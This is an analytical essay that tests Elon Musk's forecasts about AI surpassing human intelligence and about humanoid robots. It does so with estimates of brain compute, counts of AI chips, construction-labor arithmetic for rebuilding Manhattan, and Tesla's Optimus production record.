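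Marcus explained why he wouldn't have taken it either. He understood Musk to mean that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do, so Marcus and Hankejh would win if they found one piece of such work that the best humans could do and AI could not. Marcus listed eleven things ordinary people do that he doubted AI would manage by the deadline, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film, picking up a new video game within hours and writing a legal brief without inventing cases. He added three that only the most skilled people manage, such as making a Nobel-caliber discovery.

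The list is less fair than the bet because seven of the eleven everyday tasks need a body or a vehicle, like cleaning a strange house or riding a mountain bike through a forest. A very intelligent machine might still be unable to ride a bike. Marcus admitted that AI might manage some of the items in time. He later agreed to a different bet, about AI at the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he says he took its tasks from his earlier lists but avoided ones that depended on advances in hardware.

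Musk would still have lost the bet on its original terms, which ran to the end of 2025. Rocket engineering is intellectual work that the best humans can do, and he had said himself that AI could not do it. Marcus repeated the offer after the Riyadh talk in October 2024, by which time Musk's forecast ran to October 2026.

### Early, or wrong?

The best case for Musk is that he correctly predicted what was coming but expected it a little too soon. If AI smarter than any human arrives by the end of 2027, his outer limit at Davos, the date in his March 2024 post will have been two years too early. The date of about 2060 from the researchers in the 2017 survey will have been more than thirty years too late. Someone who planned around Musk's date would have been much better prepared than someone who planned around the researchers' date. Musk had also said only "probably", which allows for some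 misses.

This is a decent argument, and by late 2026 it was stronger than when Marcus wrote his list, since AI had begun to solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. But the milestone has to arrive before anyone can say that Musk was merely early, and by December 2026 it had not. The error would also be large compared with the length of the forecast. In March 2024 Musk predicted that AI would reach the milestone within about 21 months. If it takes until the end of 2027, it will have taken about 45 months, more than twice as long. The same error applied to his June 2026 forecast would turn four or five years into nine or ten.

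Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially for things he is trying to sell. SpaceX was supposed to reach Mars by 2024. Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late, though people who had bet that it would never come out were also wrong. Musk seems comfortable with being too optimistic. He ended the Davos conversation by recommending, for quality of life, "being an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right".

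## What the sum of all human intelligence could mean

In two earlier remarks, Musk treated intelligence as something that can be counted in hardware, which hints at what he means by the sum of all human intelligence.

The first is his April 2024 forecast to Tangen that AI's "sentient compute" would exceed all humans in five years. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reprinted a longer passage that includes Musk's reasoning. Musk said the computers coming online for AI were increasing tenfold "at least every nine months", with "many, many software breakthroughs" on top, and that the resulting curve "looks insane". His argument was therefore mostly that computer chips must overtake human brains because the number of chips grows much faster.

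"Sentient" is an odd word here because it means able to feel, and nobody knows how to measure feeling in a chip. Musk probably meant compute that does something like thinking, rather than compute used for tasks such as selecting advertisements.

Musk made the other remark on 16 June 2026, five days before his reply to Diamandis. He wrote that a millionth of the Sun's power, if used for AI, would far exceed a million times humanity's intelligence. This is a claim about what a given amount of energy could do, not about when anyone will have it, though Business Today's *'Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power'* (2026) called it a "staggering prediction". The claim depends on more energy meaning more intelligence.

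### Four ways to count

"Exceeds the sum" has at least four possible meanings. AI could have more compute than all human brains combined, use more electrical power, do more intellectual work in a year, or have more ability, meaning that it could beat any group of people at any task. Two examples that nobody considers smarter than humanity help to test these readings: a pile of a billion pocket calculators, each doing perhaps a thousand operations a second on a tenth of a milliwatt, and a chess engine on a laptop.

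| Reading | AI passes the sum when | A billion calculators | A chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Its chips can do more operations per second than all brains | No, about a thousandth of one brain | No, less than one brain |
| Electrical power | Its chips use more electricity than all brains | No, about 5,000 brains | No, about three brains |
| Work | It does more intellectual work in a year than all people | Yes, in arithmetic | Yes, in chess |
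| Ability | It beats any group of people at any task | Only at arithmetic | Only at chess |

The calculators fail the compute test only because of how the table counts a brain's operations. People take several seconds to add two long numbers, so if the table counted only conscious arithmetic, the calculators would easily beat humanity. Instead, it counts the operations a computer would need to do everything a brain does, including seeing and talking. Even by that count, a trillion calculators for every person on Earth would match the compute of all human brains and pass the test, though they still couldn't write a letter.

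Electrical power is a worse measure. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion brains use about 164 gigawatts. About 82 million boiling electric kettles use the same amount, so equal power use doesn't imply equal intelligence. By this measure, an AI company that halved the electricity its models needed would also appear to have halved their intelligence.

Work is closer to what most people care about, but it needs a unit. One option is the number of hours people would have needed to do what AI did that year. By that count the calculators were superhuman long ago, because companies once employed rooms full of clerks to do sums by hand. Another option is the money the work is worth, but the price of a job collapses once a machine does it cheaply. The work of a billion calculators would be worth an enormous amount at 1930 wages, but it is worth almost nothing at today's prices. Economists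 have the same problem when they compare the output of two distant years. A fair test would have to fix the list of tasks and their prices in advance, say as they stood in June 2026.

The forecast is hardest to meet if intelligence means ability, because it would be false if any group of people still beat AI at a single task. This reading also fits some of Musk's words best. In Riyadh he spoke of what "all humans can do combined", and his forecasts about AI surpassing a single human are clearly about ability. In the Tangen interview he used both measures in one sentence, ability for the single human and compute for everybody, so the two dates in that forecast refer to different measures.

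### Whether intelligence adds up

Intelligence can only be summed if it is measured in units that can be added. IQ points can't be added, so two people with an IQ of 100 do not make one person with an IQ of 200. This is because an IQ score only describes where someone stands among other people, with the average defined as 100, and the scale has no true zero.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner, in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), argued that how group members' abilities combine depends on the task. When a group shovels snow, its output is roughly the sum of its members' work. When a group tries to solve a riddle, only one member needs to see the answer, so the group is about as good as its best member. When climbers share a rope, the slowest sets the pace. Checking a million tax returns is like shoveling snow, while finding the key idea of a proof is more like solving a riddle.

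In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played an internet game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote with help from several strong young players. He won in 62 moves. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, but it didn't beat the best individual. Modern engines are much stronger than Kasparov was, so one would almost certainly beat all human players together. In tasks like this, AI that passes the best person has more or less passed everybody, and the three to five years Musk puts between those two milestones would be far too long.

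Other achievements, such as making AI chips, need many people because no single person could manage them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that companies such as Nvidia design the chips, one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, three companies supply most of the special memory, and a single Dutch company builds the machines that etch the finest features. An AI as good as the best engineer at any one of these companies would still be far from replacing the whole chain, so a gap of several years seems quite reasonable here.

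Crowds can also improve on their members by averaging. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that 787 people at a livestock show had guessed the weight of an ox, and that the middle guess was within 1% of the truth. This works because one person's error tends to cancel another's, and it works less well when people make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two guessers have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* guesses is worth

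*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, a million guesses are worth about two. Copies of one AI model have the same training and so presumably many of the same blind spots, which means that a million of them asked the same question may add very little to one. They can still divide up a long job between them, so the objection applies to judgment more than to labor.

Psychologists disagree about how much a group's performance depends on its members' intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, but members' individual intelligence predicted group performance only weakly. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions and took turns in conversation.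 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), tested smaller samples and found nearly the opposite, with individual IQ explaining about 80% of the differences between groups. Both studies tested only small groups, and neither gives a reason to add up the scores of eight billion people, whose combined intelligence depends on how they organize themselves as well as on how clever they are.

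### The compute of eight billion brains

Compute can be added up, at least on paper, and researchers have published estimates for both brains and chips. Anyone can therefore work out when AI will pass the sum in this sense, using Kurzweil's 2005 method with better data.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, was then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured compute in FLOP/s, the number of simple arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that a computer does in a second.

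Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that estimates the operations needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. A signal crosses each of them about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and he allowed 1 to 100 operations to imitate what happens each time. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high ones give 10¹⁷.

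He used his other methods mainly as checks. One takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Another uses the brain's energy budget and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. He only touched on a method that uses the brain's internal communication as evidence.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that this requires more than 10²¹. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists other estimates, which differ widely. The engineer Eric Drexler estimated less than 10¹⁵. A comparison of how quickly brains and computers pass messages around a network gives 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷, and simulating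 every neuron's firing would take about 10¹⁸.

With Carlsmith's middle figure, the total for humanity is

10¹⁵ × 8.2 × 10⁹ = 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s,

and his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per brain makes it anything from 8.2 × 10²² to 8.2 × 10²⁶.

### The world's AI chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures AI compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI companies use widely. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, one H100 has the compute of about two human brains, so humanity has the compute of 4.1 billion H100s.

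Chip companies had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only about 16 million were probably running, because chips take time to install. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held through December, about 42 million were running by the end of 2026.

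One can check this figure against the power capacity of data centers. Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centers whose computing equipment can together draw 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, so if the others are similar, the 99 sites hold about 17 million. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 37 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 22 million to 57 million given the uncertainty in the 46%.

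A press report, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), implies a slightly higher number. It states that about 60 large sites had 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the compute in use, which puts the total at 44 million. That is probably too high for July, because some of those sites were still under construction. Forty million is a fair round figure for December 2026.

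### When AI compute would match humanity's

If *N* is the number of people, *b* the compute of one brain, *C* the compute of all AI chips and *d* the time *C* takes to double, then AI matches humanity after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*Nb* / *C*).

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, according to Epoch AI. The total in use has grown at about the same rate. If humanity has the equivalent of 4.1 billion H100s and AI has 40 million, humanity's total is about 104 times AI's. At this growth rate, AI would need 6.7 doublings to match it, which would take five years from December 2026.

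| FLOP/s per brain | All brains, in H100-equivalents | Doublings needed | Date if AI compute doubles every 9 months | Date if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 41 million | 0 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 4.1 billion | 6.7 | December 2031 | August 2033 |
| 10¹⁷ | 410 billion | 13.3 | December 2036 | 2040 |
| 10²¹ | 4.1 million billion | 26.6 | 2046 | 2053 |

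The middle estimate falls six months outside Musk's window of mid-2030 to mid-2031. At the nine-month rate, the date falls inside the window if matching a brain takes between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range. Musk's forecast is therefore reasonable if the sum of human intelligence is measured in compute.

It is hard to give Musk much credit for picking a reasonable date, because almost any date from now to the late 2030s would also be reasonable. Nobody knows the brain's compute to within a factor of 100, and an error of that size moves the date by log₂ 100, or 6.6 doublings, which take five years at the current rate.

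Errors in the other inputs matter much less. If only 22 million H100-equivalents are running instead of 40 million, the date moves back by eight months. Using 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit would roughly halve what the chips can do and delay the date by one doubling time. Five years of population growth would delay it by about two weeks.

Musk's word "sentient" might mean that AI compute has to double about once more. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, together had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, place advertisements or run smaller models. If an algorithm for choosing Instagram posts doesn't count as intelligence, its chips should be left out, which would move the middle date to the second half of 2032.

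The assumption about growth is weaker than it looks in the short formula. At today's efficiency, 4.1 billion H100-equivalents would need about 3,800 gigawatts, more than all the world's power stations generate on average. Leading chips get about 40% more efficient each year, so after five years the requirement would be nearer 700 gigawatts, still well above the average electricity use of the United States. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the data centers would cost about $27 trillion. More than $11 trillion of that, roughly a tenth of annual world output, would fall in the final year.

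Companies were on course to spend about $1 trillion on AI chips and data centers in 2026. Epoch AI argued in May that the fastest recent growth cannot last unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Musk expects such a boom, and it could happen, but using it to defend the date assumes that AI will already be doing much of the world's work before it has as much compute as the world's brains. Without a boom, the 12-month column or something slower is the better guide.

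### Musk's growth rate against the record

Musk's figure of tenfold every nine months would have produced far more compute than exists. From April 2024 to June 2026 is 26 months, and

10^(26/9) ≈ 775.

Epoch AI's sales estimates for each chip and quarter up to the end of March 2024 add up to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A 775-fold increase would have brought that to 1.9 billion by June 2026, nearly half of humanity's total on Carlsmith's middle figure. Even on the generous figure of 44 million for that summer, AI compute had grown about 18-fold.

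The sales figures up to the end of 2025 need less guesswork. The total grew eightfold in 21 months, from 2.5 million to about 20 million, whereas Musk's rate would have given about a 215-fold increase. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a similar increase to the sales figures, 8.5-fold over the period.

Musk had some excuse, because he made the claim just after an exceptional year, when companies were rushing to buy chips following the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023. He also first said tenfold "every year" before shortening the period to nine months. For 2023, tenfold a year was an exaggeration, but not a wild one. His mistake was to exaggerate the fastest period of growth and treat it as the trend. Forecasters who looked at how many chips the factories could make came much closer. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*,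 published in 2025 alongside a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. Forty million H100-equivalents growing 2.5-fold in a year would reach exactly that number.

His growth rate doesn't fit his own date either. Starting from 2.5 million H100-equivalents in April 2024, tenfold growth every nine months would reach humanity's 4.1 billion in 29 months, in September 2026, but Musk said five years. At that rate, five years would be right only if matching a brain took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, well above Carlsmith's range. He may have expected growth to slow, since he said the forecast depended on having enough electricity and hardware. More likely, he never did the calculation and cited the growth figure to support a guess of "5 years".

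On this reading, Musk's forecast of a date in the early 2030s now looks about right, partly because compute grew much more slowly than he claimed.

### Electrical power and the Sun

If the sum means electrical power, AI would pass it sooner. Epoch AI's 99 sites account for 15.7 gigawatts. If their share of AI's power is the same as their share of its compute, 46%, the worldwide total is about 34 gigawatts. Human brains together use 164 gigawatts, nearly five times as much. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improving by 40%, AI's power use grows about 1.8-fold a year and would pass 164 gigawatts in the second half of 2029. That would make Musk's June forecast a little late. Few people would regard this as a milestone, though, because it would come two years before AI matched humanity in compute, and only because chips use more energy than brains for the same amount of compute.

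The solar post is more interesting, because it compares energy with intelligence directly. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a millionth of that is 3.8 × 10²⁰. At 20 watts per brain, this is enough for

3.8 × 10²⁰ / 20 = 1.9 × 10¹⁹ brains,

or 2.3 billion times the present population. Musk claimed only that the result would far exceed a million, so AI could be 2,000 times less efficient than the brain and he would still be right.

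Current chips are well within that margin if Carlsmith's middle figure is right. At 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, matching one brain's compute takes about 460 watts, 23 times what the brain uses. A millionth of the Sun's power would run 100 million times humanity's compute. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead, the multiple falls to almost exactly one million, and "far exceed" would be true only with better chips. Musk's arithmetic holds for nearly all of the plausible range, if intelligence is the same as compute.

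Musk told Diamandis that a millionth of the Sun's energy was a million times civilization's electricity, which understated the ratio by a factor of about a hundred.

None of this makes the forecast for 2030 or 2031 more likely to come true. A millionth of the Sun's output is over 2,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the machines that collect it would have to be in space. If AI's power use started at 34 gigawatts and grew 1.8-fold every year, it would reach a millionth of the Sun's output in about 40 years.

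### What equal compute would show about ability

On the middle estimate, forty million H100-equivalents already have the compute of about 79 million brains. If the low end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, is right, AI matched all of humanity in compute at about the end of 2026. Yet AI still did worse than good professionals at many ordinary jobs then. So either matching a brain takes a good deal more than 10¹³ FLOP/s, or equal compute doesn't bring equal ability. The second is very likely true however much compute a brain has, because the H100 had the compute of two brains on the middle estimate when it came out in 2022, and nobody could make one do the job of two people.

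Carlsmith had already made the same point. He wrote that his figures assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create", and that a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. Operations per second are often not the main limit on such systems. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store the strengths of all its connections, about 10,000 terabytes of data, and had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

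The parity sum also leaves out training, which takes far more compute than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that took about 10¹⁹ operations to train, a billion times the 10¹⁰ or so it needs to classify one picture. There could be enough chips to run eight billion artificial minds even if no one had managed to train a useful one.

This last point can also support Musk's forecast. Each child has to learn to read, while a company can train a model once and copy it onto every chip it owns. If anyone produces a model as able as a very good scientist, there could be many millions of copies almost overnight, and none would need schooling or sleep. Compute would then be a reasonable guide to total intelligence, because the models would have the ability they now lack. Musk's argument is much better as a description of what happens after AI matches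 the best individuals than as a reason to expect that it will.

Musk's supporters can add that software is also improving, as he told Tangen. Epoch AI has found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware and competition account for part of this. It expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones quickly. If better software only doubled what each chip can do every year, and hardware grew 2.5-fold, effective compute would grow fivefold a year, and the middle date for parity would move from December 2031 to late 2029. By Li's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, grew almost that fast, 4.6-fold in a year.

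This is a good reply to anyone who thinks hardware is the limit, but it is weaker evidence that AI will be able to do things it cannot do now. A falling price for a given level of performance means that AI can do the same tasks for less money, not that it can do new ones. Developers can spend the savings on training larger models, which has so far produced new abilities with impressive regularity, but no one knows how much more compute would help with the tasks that AI still fails.

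To put numbers on the work reading, suppose a billion people each do 2,000 hours of paid mental work a year, or two trillion hours in total. Forty million H100-equivalents running day and night provide about 350 billion chip-hours a year, so each chip-hour would have to yield nearly six hours of professional work. That isn't absurd, since a chip can serve many users at once and generates text faster than a person can write it. Counting every waking hour of all 8.2 billion people instead raises the requirement to about 137 hours. More chips and better software can close either gap for tasks that AI does well, but adding chips yields no work on tasks it can't do.

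Matching humanity's compute is neither sufficient nor necessary for AI to outdo everyone. Enough calculators would match it but could still only do arithmetic, while a chess engine beats all of humanity at chess with less compute than a single brain. AI could therefore outdo every group of people well before 2031 with less compute than humanity has, or have a hundred times humanity's compute and still need human colleagues.

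## The claim that robots could build Manhattan in six months

On 20 June 2026, the day before Musk posted his AI forecast, David Holz wrote on X that 5 million humanoid robots working nonstop could build Manhattan in about six months. He asked readers to imagine a world with 10 billion such robots by 2045. Musk replied only "Amazing abundance for all!", but many outlets later credited him with Holz's claim.

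Musk had endorsed one of Holz's robot forecasts before. In early 2024 Holz wrote that people should expect a billion humanoid robots on Earth in the 2040s and a hundred billion robots across the solar system in the 2060s. Musk replied, "Probably something like that, provided the foundations ..." according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says to expect roughly 1 billion humanoid robots in 2040s*. By 2026 Holz had raised his figure for the 2040s tenfold, and Musk no longer attached a condition. But his 2026 reply was an exclamation, which is weaker evidence of his beliefs than "probably something like that", and nothing in it suggests that he had checked the six-month estimate.

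### Whether the labor is enough

Holz's robots would supply

5 × 10⁶ robots × 24 hours × 182.5 days ≈ 22 × 10⁹ hours,

or 22 billion hours of work. The Empire State Building makes a good test, because its builders worked fast, with the tools of 1930, on the kind of building Manhattan is known for. They spent about 7 million hours on the site and put up about 2.8 million square feet of floor, which comes to 2.5 hours per square foot.

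Manhattan has very roughly 1.7 billion square feet of floor. The census counts about 900,000 homes there, and at 1,000 square feet each, including a share of the halls and stairs, they account for 900 million. Offices add around 500 million, and shops, hotels, schools and hospitals perhaps 300 million. At the Empire State Building's rate, the whole job takes

2.5 × 1.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ hours,

a fifth of what Holz's robots could supply. Five million robots as good as the builders of 1930 would finish in 36 days.

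Ordinary houses take even less labor. *Rapid Construction Techniques*, a 2023 blog post on austinvernon.site, estimates that a modern house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labor. For a typical new American house of about 2,400 square feet, that is 0.6 to 2.1 hours per square foot.

No existing robot works as well as a human builder, so the real margin is smaller. Fortune (2024) reported that many humanoid robots could run for only four or five hours before recharging. The blogger elsewhere assumes a robot half as capable as a person that works 16 hours a day. Five million of those would do 7.3 billion human hours of work in six months, which is still enough for the buildings and leaves 3 billion hours for everything else.

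The subway would use up more than a third of that. The first phase of the Second Avenue line, which opened in 2017, cost about $4.5 billion for three new stations, among the highest prices ever paid for a subway. Manhattan has about 150 stations. At $1.5 billion each, with half the money going to labor at $100 an hour, they would take 1.1 billion hours. The remaining 1.9 billion hours would have to cover bridges, road tunnels, streets, water mains and sewers, which seems tight but possible.

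The labor claim is weaker if the robots also have to make the materials. The Empire State Building's 7 million hours don't include the work of rolling the steel and quarrying the stone. If making the materials took twice as much labor as construction, Manhattan's buildings would take 13 billion hours in total, and the robots would have to work around the clock at well over half of human speed.

Some roboticists would not choose humanoids for this job. RJ Scaringe, the head of the electric carmaker Rivian, said that people evolved their shape for reasons unrelated to manufacturing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026). He has a stake in the argument, since he also chairs a company that builds factory robots. But his point holds for construction too, where one excavator can outdig a crowd of people with shovels. Defenders of the human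 shape usually argue that a humanoid can use any tool that people already use, which presumably includes an excavator. Either way, better machinery reduces the hours of work needed, which makes Holz's labor figure easier to meet.

### Materials, order of work and crowding

Labor is only one of the things that decide how long a building takes. The whole job takes at least as long as the slowest of three:

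*T* ≥ max( *W* / (*n* × *h* × *e*), *M* / *r*, *S* ).

*W* is the hours of work, *n* is the number of robots, *h* is the hours each robot works per day, and *e* is a robot's speed relative to a person's. *M* is the weight of the materials, and *r* is the weight that can arrive each day. *S* is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Adding robots reduces only the first term, which is already the smallest.

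The Empire State Building weighs about 330,000 metric tons. If the rest of Manhattan weighs as much per square foot, its buildings total about 200 million tons, and builders would have to deliver 1.1 million tons a day to finish in six months. With trucks carrying 20 tons each, that means one delivery every 1.6 seconds around the clock. Ships and barges are more realistic for an island. The port of Ningbo-Zhoushan in China, the world's busiest by tonnage, handles about three times that much weight a day. The deliveries are therefore possible, but builders would first need to construct one of the world's largest ports on the empty island.

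Steel is scarcer than port space. The Empire State Building contains about 52,000 tons of it, and at that rate Manhattan would need 32 million tons. That estimate is high because many of the borough's older buildings are mostly brick. American mills make about 40 million tons in six months, so the builders would have to stockpile or import a lot of the steel. Mills worldwide make more than 900 million tons in the same period.

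The need to do construction work in a set order is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The Empire State Building took 410 days. If its crews worked about 48 hours a week, that was about 2,800 working hours, which would fit into 117 days of round-the-clock work. In 2015, a Chinese company, Broad Sustainable Building, put up a 57-story tower in 19 working days, after spending more than four months making the parts in a factory. Robots would still have to lay pipes before paving streets and wait for concrete to harden. Even so, a single tower built in 117 days would leave about two months of the six to spare. A city requires longer sequences of work, because its tunnels, port and power supply must come before much of the rest.

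On an empty island, crowding would be worst at the start, before there are any floors to stand on. Manhattan covers about 59 square kilometers, which gives each of the 5 million robots 12 square meters of land, the size of a small bedroom, before setting anything aside for parks, streets or piles of bricks. People have worked in tighter conditions. At the busiest point in 1930, about 3,400 people were working on the Empire State Building's two-acre site, or one for every 2.4 square meters. They could do this because they were spread over dozens of floors and the finished city around them had streets for the trucks.

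Holz could also use fewer robots. At human speed, 1 million robots working nonstop for six months would supply the 4.3 billion hours that the buildings need, and each would have 59 square meters of space. The other 4 million would mainly make up for robots that are slow or broken.

Planning may be the hardest part to fit into six months. austinvernon.site describes a competition in which builders finished a house in under three hours, after a team from every trade had spent months designing it and working out the sequence. The blogger adds that crews doing everything at once can't cut each piece to fit the last one, which is how workers who go step by step correct for warped lumber or a bad measurement. Inspection would also need a new system, and he suggests having a small team at city hall watch video from the robots.

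Holz is therefore right, by a good margin, that the robots could supply enough labor. But they probably couldn't finish in six months unless somebody had already drawn up the plans, built the port and stockpiled the steel, and that preparation could take years.

### How many robots Musk expects

Musk's forecasts are at least as bold as Holz's. Fortune's *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people* (2023) reports that he made that prediction in March 2023. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reports that he predicted at least 100 million in five years, and perhaps a billion, in a Forbes interview on 18 May 2026. At a meeting of G20 innovation ministers on 1 September, he predicted a billion within ten years. 每经网's *马斯克预测未来世界：20年后可能有1000亿台人形机器人* (2026) reports that on 23 September he told the Chinese broadcaster CCTV to expect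 at least a billion in ten years, perhaps 10 billion in 15 and 100 billion in 20. On that schedule, the world would reach 10 billion in 2041, about four years before Holz's date.

Musk's two forecasts of a billion robots are consistent. In May he gave a billion in five years as the top of his range, and in September he firmly expected a billion in ten years.

The research firm Frost & Sullivan, whose figures EconoTimes cites, estimated that companies sold 36,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, compared with 35,000 in all of 2025. Adding a few thousand from earlier years gives about 75,000 by mid-2026. The yearly growth that Holz's number needs is then

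(10¹⁰ / 75,000)^(1/19) ≈ 1.86,

or 86% a year for 19 years, which is a doubling every 13 months. The same calculation works for Musk's forecasts:

| Forecast | Humanoid robots | Target date | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 18 May 2026 | 100 million at least | May 2031 | 4.3-fold |
| Musk, 18 May 2026 | Perhaps 1 billion | May 2031 | 7-fold |
| Musk, 1 September 2026 | 1 billion | September 2036 | 2.5-fold |
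| Holz, 20 June 2026 | 10 billion | 2045 | 1.9-fold |
| Musk, 23 September 2026 | Perhaps 10 billion | September 2041 | 2.2-fold |
| Musk, 23 September 2026 | Perhaps 100 billion | September 2046 | 2-fold |

The starting figure is high because Frost & Sullivan's count includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. The firm counted only 6,000 full-size robots with AI good enough for its stricter category. If about 10,000 of those existed by mid-2026, their number would have to slightly more than double every year to meet Holz's forecast.

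Sales in early 2026 ran at about twice the previous year's rate, so the industry was growing fast enough for Holz's forecast, though not for Musk's nearer ones. Sustaining that growth would be difficult. At 86% a year, factories would have to make about 4.6 billion robots in the last year, roughly 50 times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. At 75 kilograms each, the robots would weigh only about two and a half times as much as a year's vehicles. Phone companies already ship more than a billion phones a year, so it is possible to make complicated devices in huge numbers. But a robot has far more moving parts than a phone, and the industry would have to reach that scale from almost nothing.

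Musk also claimed in September that a billion humanoid robots "will be more productive than all humans combined" (Phillips, 2026, *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*). This claim is fairly easy to check, unlike his forecast about the sum of human intelligence. A billion robots running all day, every day would work 8.8 trillion hours a year. About 3.6 billion people have jobs, and at 2,000 hours each they work 7.2 trillion. The robots would therefore produce more than humans if they matched human speed and almost never stopped, but much less at half that speed.

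Barclays expects a much smaller market, forecasting $200 billion for humanoid robots by 2035, according to BNN Bloomberg. If that means yearly sales, it would buy 10 million robots at $20,000 each, the price Musk once gave for an Optimus. Reaching a billion robots by September 2036 at steady growth would require adding about 600 million in the last year. Even if robots cost a tenth as much by then, $200 billion would buy only 100 million.

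### What Tesla has built

Tesla's plans would supply only part of what Musk predicts. The company plans to follow its million-a-year line in Fremont, California, with one in Austin, Texas, that would build about 10 million a year of a new model, Optimus 4, according to Phillips. Even if Fremont ran at full speed from the end of 2027 and Austin from the start of 2029, which would be very quick, Tesla would have built fewer than 30 million robots by May 2031. Other companies would have to make more than 70 million to reach the 100 million in Musk's lower forecast.

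Tesla's board chose a much lower number when it set Musk's pay. In November 2025 shareholders approved an award of about $1 trillion in shares, and one of its conditions is a million Optimus robots within ten years, The Post Millennial reported. Musk expects a billion humanoid robots in the world by about the same date. The comparison doesn't refute him, because a board has good reasons to set goals that its chief executive might meet, but it does suggest that Tesla isn't planning for a billion.

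Musk's record on Optimus is worse than his record on AI:

| Date of target | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025, high production for other companies hopefully in 2026 | None doing useful work by January 2026, no outside deliveries by December 2026 |
| Early 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, about 1,000 of them doing productive work | Several hundred, which Tesla used for learning |
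| For 2026 | 50,000 to 100,000 robots, and a rate of a million a year by December | Early production only, with the full rate at least a year off in October |
| October and December 2026 | Useful robots at scale around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

The targets for 2025 and 2026 and the results for 2025 come from Electrek's *Elon Musk shuts down ‘4D chess’ theory on Tesla Optimus production* (2026). The title refers to a fan's theory that Tesla was ahead of schedule and hiding it from competitors. Musk rejected the theory, replying that production would be "extremely slow at first, as everything is new."

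Musk explained the delay in more detail to investors in October 2026. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had installed most of the Fremont line and begun early production, but was still changing parts of the design. Musk agreed with one of his engineers that the hand was the main hardware problem. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and they can't heal like skin. Tesla also doesn't have a large fleet of robots to learn from, as it has with cars, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

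Parts are another bottleneck. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk spoke repeatedly about what the company could not yet make, according to 肖 (2026), in *马斯克重磅表态：特斯拉80%收入将来自机器人*. A million robots need about 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact gears that let a small motor move a joint slowly and with force. That is about six times what the world makes in a year, so current output could supply fewer than 170,000 robots a year. Holz's 5 million robots would need thirty years of output. Tesla is developing its own method of making the gears.

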